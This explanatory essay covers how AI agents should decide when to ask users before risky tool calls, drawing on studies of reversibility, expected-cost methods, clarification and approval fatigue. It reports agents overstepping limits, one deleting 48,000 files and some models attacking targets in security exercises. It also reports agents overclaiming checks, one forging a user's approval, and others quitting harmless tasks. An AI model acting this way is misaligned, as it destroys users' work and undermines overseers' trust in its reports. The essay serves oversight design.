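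| Who can undo the action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, immediately | Editing a file that the software has saved | The agent goes ahead |
| The user, with some effort | Deleting a database that has a recent backup | The agent asks unless the repair would be cheap |
| Nobody | Deleting a database that has no backup | The agent makes a backup if it can, then asks |

The same command can belong in any of these rows, so the software has to grade each call, not just the tool. It may also have to inspect what the call runs. The agent that deleted 48,000 working files did so through a script it had written. The command to run that script didn't show the risk. To detect it, the software would have had to read the script and follow the links to the live project. If the software can't determine what an action will affect, treating the action as irreversible is safest, although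 this means more questions for the user.

Reversible actions can still do harm. Suppose the agent renames the database instead of deleting it, and the database turns out to be live. The customer records survive, but billing stops until someone changes the name back. Say this outage costs $2,000, compared with $50,000 for losing the records. If the agent is 97% sure the database isn't live and the user catches 80% of mistakes, asking before renaming saves $48 on average. That is less than the $1,200 saved by asking before a deletion, but more than the $1 cost of the question. The agent should therefore choose renaming over deletion and still ask first.

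An agent may also doubt that its target is real. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to act as if side effects were real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if they were probably in a simulation. This is a sensible default, but it might not have prevented the attacks that Claude models made during cybersecurity exercises, because a model told that it had no internet access could take that as permission to treat its targets as simulated.

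The classifier that screens tool calls in Claude Code gives some idea of how well automatic grading works, although its decisions also depend on what the user has authorised. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. An agent that makes 200 ordinary calls a day would therefore face about one needless block a day. The miss rate is less certain because the sample was small, and could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

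### Choosing the cheapest response

A reversibility grade shows how bad a mistake could be, but not how likely it is. *CATWAY*, the robot method that compares the expected costs of executing, asking and refusing, accounts for both severity and likelihood. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot can't do it) or unsafe. The operator sets a cost for each response to each kind of instruction. The main experiment used these costs.

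| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a software agent used the same costs and judged the cleanup request 80% likely to be clear, 15% likely to be ambiguous and 5% likely to be unsafe. The average costs would be:

- executing: 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.75
- asking: 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.90
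- refusing: 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.65

The agent should therefore ask, although neither doubt would justify a question by itself. If the request were 15% likely to be ambiguous and otherwise clear, the expected loss would be 0.75 for executing and 0.85 for asking. If it were 5% likely to be unsafe and otherwise clear, the expected loss would be 1.00 for executing and 1.05 for asking. Software that compared each risk with its own limit, instead of adding up the expected losses, would let the deletion through.

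The method estimates the probabilities by having the model classify the instruction ten times and score it for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical formula, fitted on household instructions, combines the classifications and scores. In tests with three small models, the average penalty was 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of these just told the model the penalty for each error.

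The method also did fairly well on other kinds of instruction without being refitted. It had a significantly lower cost than the simpler approaches in 9 of 18 comparisons in two new robot settings and in 10 of 18 on a separate smart-home test, and its cost was never significantly higher. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, though with that many trials the true rate could still be about 2%.

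An average cost of 0.28 is equivalent to asking a needless question about 28% of instructions. The full method also needs eleven model responses for every decision, which may be acceptable before deleting a database but would be wasteful before every file edit. A less demanding version needs two responses.

A version that relied on the ten votes alone sometimes failed because the votes are often unanimous, and every instruction that gets ten votes for "clear" receives the same probability. Suppose the model is right about 90% of those instructions, but the stakes require 95% before the robot may act. The robot will then ask about all of them, even the obvious ones. With two of the six model setups, this version never executed a clear instruction. The additional scores prevented this because they vary between instructions even when the votes don't.

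These experiments tested decisions about written instructions to robots, not tool calls in real software. A few of the related systems that *CATWAY* surveys screen tool calls or phone actions, but the two that combine calibrated probabilities with how bad each kind of error would be have run only in simulation. The survey also cites evidence that adjusting confidence on one kind of task made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. A developer would therefore need to test the probabilities again on database commands. Coding agents are also poor at telling their successes from their failures, so in most cases the decision may depend on how bad each error would be.

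One surveyed system for phone agents combines a confidence threshold with a minimum level of caution set by fixed rules. This would suit destructive actions. The reversibility grade would determine which actions always need approval, and the agent's doubts could only add to that list. An agent that exaggerated its confidence could then avoid some optional approval requests, but not the required ones.

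### Asking what the user meant

An agent can be unsure because a step is difficult or because the user left out something important. The user can explain what they meant, but may know no more than the agent about whether a difficult step will work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent therefore reports two numbers at every step: its confidence that the next action will help complete the task, and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If this uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the planned action with a question to the user.

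Matsnev tested this on five models in a simulated shop and a simulated household, where half of the tasks had details missing. The score, F1, combines the share of questions that were necessary (precision) with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the household tasks, the new method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of a method that asked for a single confidence number, and 36% higher than that of one that also let the agent see its earlier confidence. The new method performed best for all five models in the shop and for four of the five in the household. It needs no access to the model's internal activity and no additional responses, so a developer can add it to almost any agent through the prompt.

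These are relative gains, and an agent with a respectable F1 can still ask too many questions. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, 50 of them incomplete, and asks questions on 30 of the incomplete tasks and 10 of the complete ones. It has 75% precision, 60% recall and an F1 of 0.67. An agent that asked questions on every task would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for the same F1.

A much larger share of questions is unnecessary when few requests are incomplete. If only 2% of 1,000 everyday requests lacked important details, the first agent would ask questions in about 12 of those 20 cases and in about 196 of the other 980, so about 94% of its questions would be unnecessary. A developer could raise the threshold for asking to prevent this, but the agent would then miss more of the incomplete requests.

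The method also doesn't take the stakes into account. "Clean up the old test data" may seem complete to an agent that has found one database with "test" in its name. The agent might report low uncertainty about the request and high confidence in the deletion, so the software wouldn't stop it. A vague request to tidy a scratch folder, however, could trigger a question that isn't worth anyone's time. A developer could lower the threshold for asking before destructive actions and raise it for reversible ones. When the agent is unsure about a fact, it should usually try to look it up before asking the user. For example, it could check the login records to see whether the database is in use.

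### Letting the agent quit

A simpler approach is to tell the agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve models on 144 tasks, such as transferring money and controlling a smart lock. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. A language model simulated the tools and set up situations in which the agent was likely to make a mistake. Another model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

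Each agent worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The next table compares the first and third sets for four of the models.

| Model | Share of tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
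| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Across all twelve models, safety rose by 0.39 points on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The second figure understates how much quitting reduced helpfulness, because small gains among the open models, most of which rarely quit, offset much of the loss among the proprietary ones. The six proprietary models, most of which quit often, lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average, and GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its score.

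Allowing the agents to quit had much less effect than telling them when to quit. GPT-5 quit 1% of its tasks with permission alone and 12% with instructions. Bonagiri and colleagues call the tendency to carry on a "compulsion to act". Most of the open models carried on even with explicit instructions, so a developer can't assume that a rule in the prompt will work for every model.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and was rated almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for tasks designed to go wrong, but the experiment included no ordinary, low-risk tasks, so it could not measure how often agents quit those needlessly. An agent that took the third set of instructions literally might never rename a file, because it can seldom rule out every negative consequence. Anthropic's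 test for destructive actions guards against this by also failing models that give up too early.

When an agent stops also matters. An agent that stops before the first of five deletions leaves everything as it was, but one that stops after the third may leave a database that no longer works. Before its first irreversible step, an agent should therefore check for reasons to stop. If it stops later, it should report exactly what it has already changed. For the cleanup request, asking the user a question would usually be better than quitting, because one answer could let the agent finish the job.

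### Two hundred requests a day

All of these methods can produce too many questions. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that confirming trivial actions could teach users to approve every request automatically. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day, of which two are consequential. If it asks before every call, 99% of its requests are about inconsequential actions. At ten seconds each, answering all 200 takes the user about 33 minutes a day.

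Most of the consequential actions will also be right. If one in twenty is wrong, the user sees one dangerous mistake in every 2,000 requests, or about one every ten working days, and may have stopped reading the requests by the time it appears.

Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This rate doesn't show that users are careless, because attentive users would also approve most requests if most were fine. It also doesn't show whether the 7% they refuse are the right ones. A researcher could find out by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones users approve.

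According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped checking each action and started watching the work as a whole. That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it provides little protection against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

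Users can catch more of an agent's dangerous mistakes when it asks about fewer actions, if it chooses the right ones. Suppose a user catches 20% of the dangerous mistakes they see when they get 200 requests a day, but 80% when they get two. If the agent asks about everything, 40 of every 50 dangerous mistakes go through. If it asks only about consequential actions but fails to recognise 10% of them, the user sees 45 of the 50 mistakes and catches 36, so 14 go through. At these invented rates, asking selectively catches more mistakes as long as the agent recognises more than a quarter of the dangerous actions. The real advantage depends on how much attention people regain when they get fewer requests.

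The agent can also group related actions into one request. If five deletions are all correct or all mistaken depending on whether the database is disposable, the agent only needs to ask once. Or the user can agree to limits at the start, as the 2025 Spec recommends. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, combine rules set by the user with a separate check before they act.

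Broad permission is risky because a user who approves "cleaning up test data" hasn't considered databases the agent finds later. The permission should name the databases it covers, and the agent should ask again before deleting any others.

### Rewriting the announcement

A request that interrupts the user should give them something they can judge. Suppose the agent with the cleanup job has found the database *billing_test* and writes:

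> Great news! I found the old test data and I'm clearing it out now!

This message doesn't name the database or mention last night's login. It also announces the deletion instead of asking about it, so the user may have no time to object. A better version would be:

> I haven't deleted anything yet. The next step would delete the database *billing_test*, which has 40,000 rows. I found no backup, so I couldn't undo the deletion. The name includes "test", and the newest record is from March. But the billing system logged in to it last night, and I don't know why. Does anything still use this database? I'll wait for your answer.

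In the second message, the agent tells the user what it wants to do, what that would affect, whether anyone could undo it, what it has checked and what it doesn't know. The message takes about twenty seconds to read, which is reasonable for a deletion like this but far too long for every file edit. For a reversible action, a message like "Renamed *notes.txt* to *notes-old.txt*" is enough.

Some parts of this design have more support than others.

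| Part of the message | Why include it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact database and its size | People accepted fewer wrong moves in a puzzle when they saw an exact description | Experiment on a different task |
| No "Great news!" | People accepted more wrong answers from a chatbot that was both warm and enthusiastic | Experiment on a different task |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The user needs this to judge how much a mistake would cost | Reasoning |
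| What the agent checked | Agents often claim to have checked more than they did | Evidence of the problem, but not of this remedy |
| The unexplained login | It tells the user where to look | Reasoning |
| A question about the database instead of "Shall I go ahead?" | The user has to think about a fact before they can answer | Reasoning |

The message leaves out the agent's estimated probability. A number would let each user apply their own tolerance for risk, but current agents' confidence predicts too poorly which actions will fail. The login is more useful because the user can investigate it. A developer would have a better reason to include the number if tests on similar deletions had shown the agent's confidence to be informative.

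The software should also write part of the request, filling in the database's name, its size, the latest backup and the list of checks from its own records. The agent would then add only its reasons and open questions, which would prevent it from reporting a check it never made. The software should also record the user's answer directly, because Fable 5.1 once submitted an approval containing words the user had never written.

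Even an accurate message can leave out what matters most. The agent that deleted a live project couldn't have warned about links it hadn't recognised. A dry run that counted the files outside the disposable folder would have found more than 48,000, and the software could have put that number at the top of the request.

### A steady tone or a varying one

Developers still have to choose a tone for the agent's other messages. A tone that became sober before risky actions could warn users, and some users prefer a more careful manner for more serious tasks. This approach would also keep the friendliness that many people enjoy when little is at stake.

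An agent's tone fails as a warning when the agent underestimates the danger, because its cheerfulness then falsely reassures the user. A steady, plain tone avoids the false reassurance, but it gives no warning either.

A label such as "Can't be undone" can provide the warning instead of the agent's tone. The software would add it based on the command, its target and any backups, however the agent sounded. Users could also learn to trust a missing label too much, so labels don't remove the problem. But a developer can test them on thousands of past commands and correct the rules without retraining the model. Tone is harder to control because it can change with the model, the persona and the user's settings.

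A plain tone has drawbacks too. Some users may find it dull and read less of what the agent writes, and others may trust it too readily, as a participant in the Magentic-UI study trusted a wrong log entry. No published experiment appears to have compared a steady tone with a varying one while people approved an agent's actions, so the choice between them rests mainly on reasoning.

That reasoning favours a plain tone for every message about an action, even when the action seems harmless, because the agent may have misjudged it. The agent can still be friendly in the rest of the conversation. If a user wants exclamation marks everywhere, the developer can allow them, provided that the label and the facts about the database come from the software rather than the agent.
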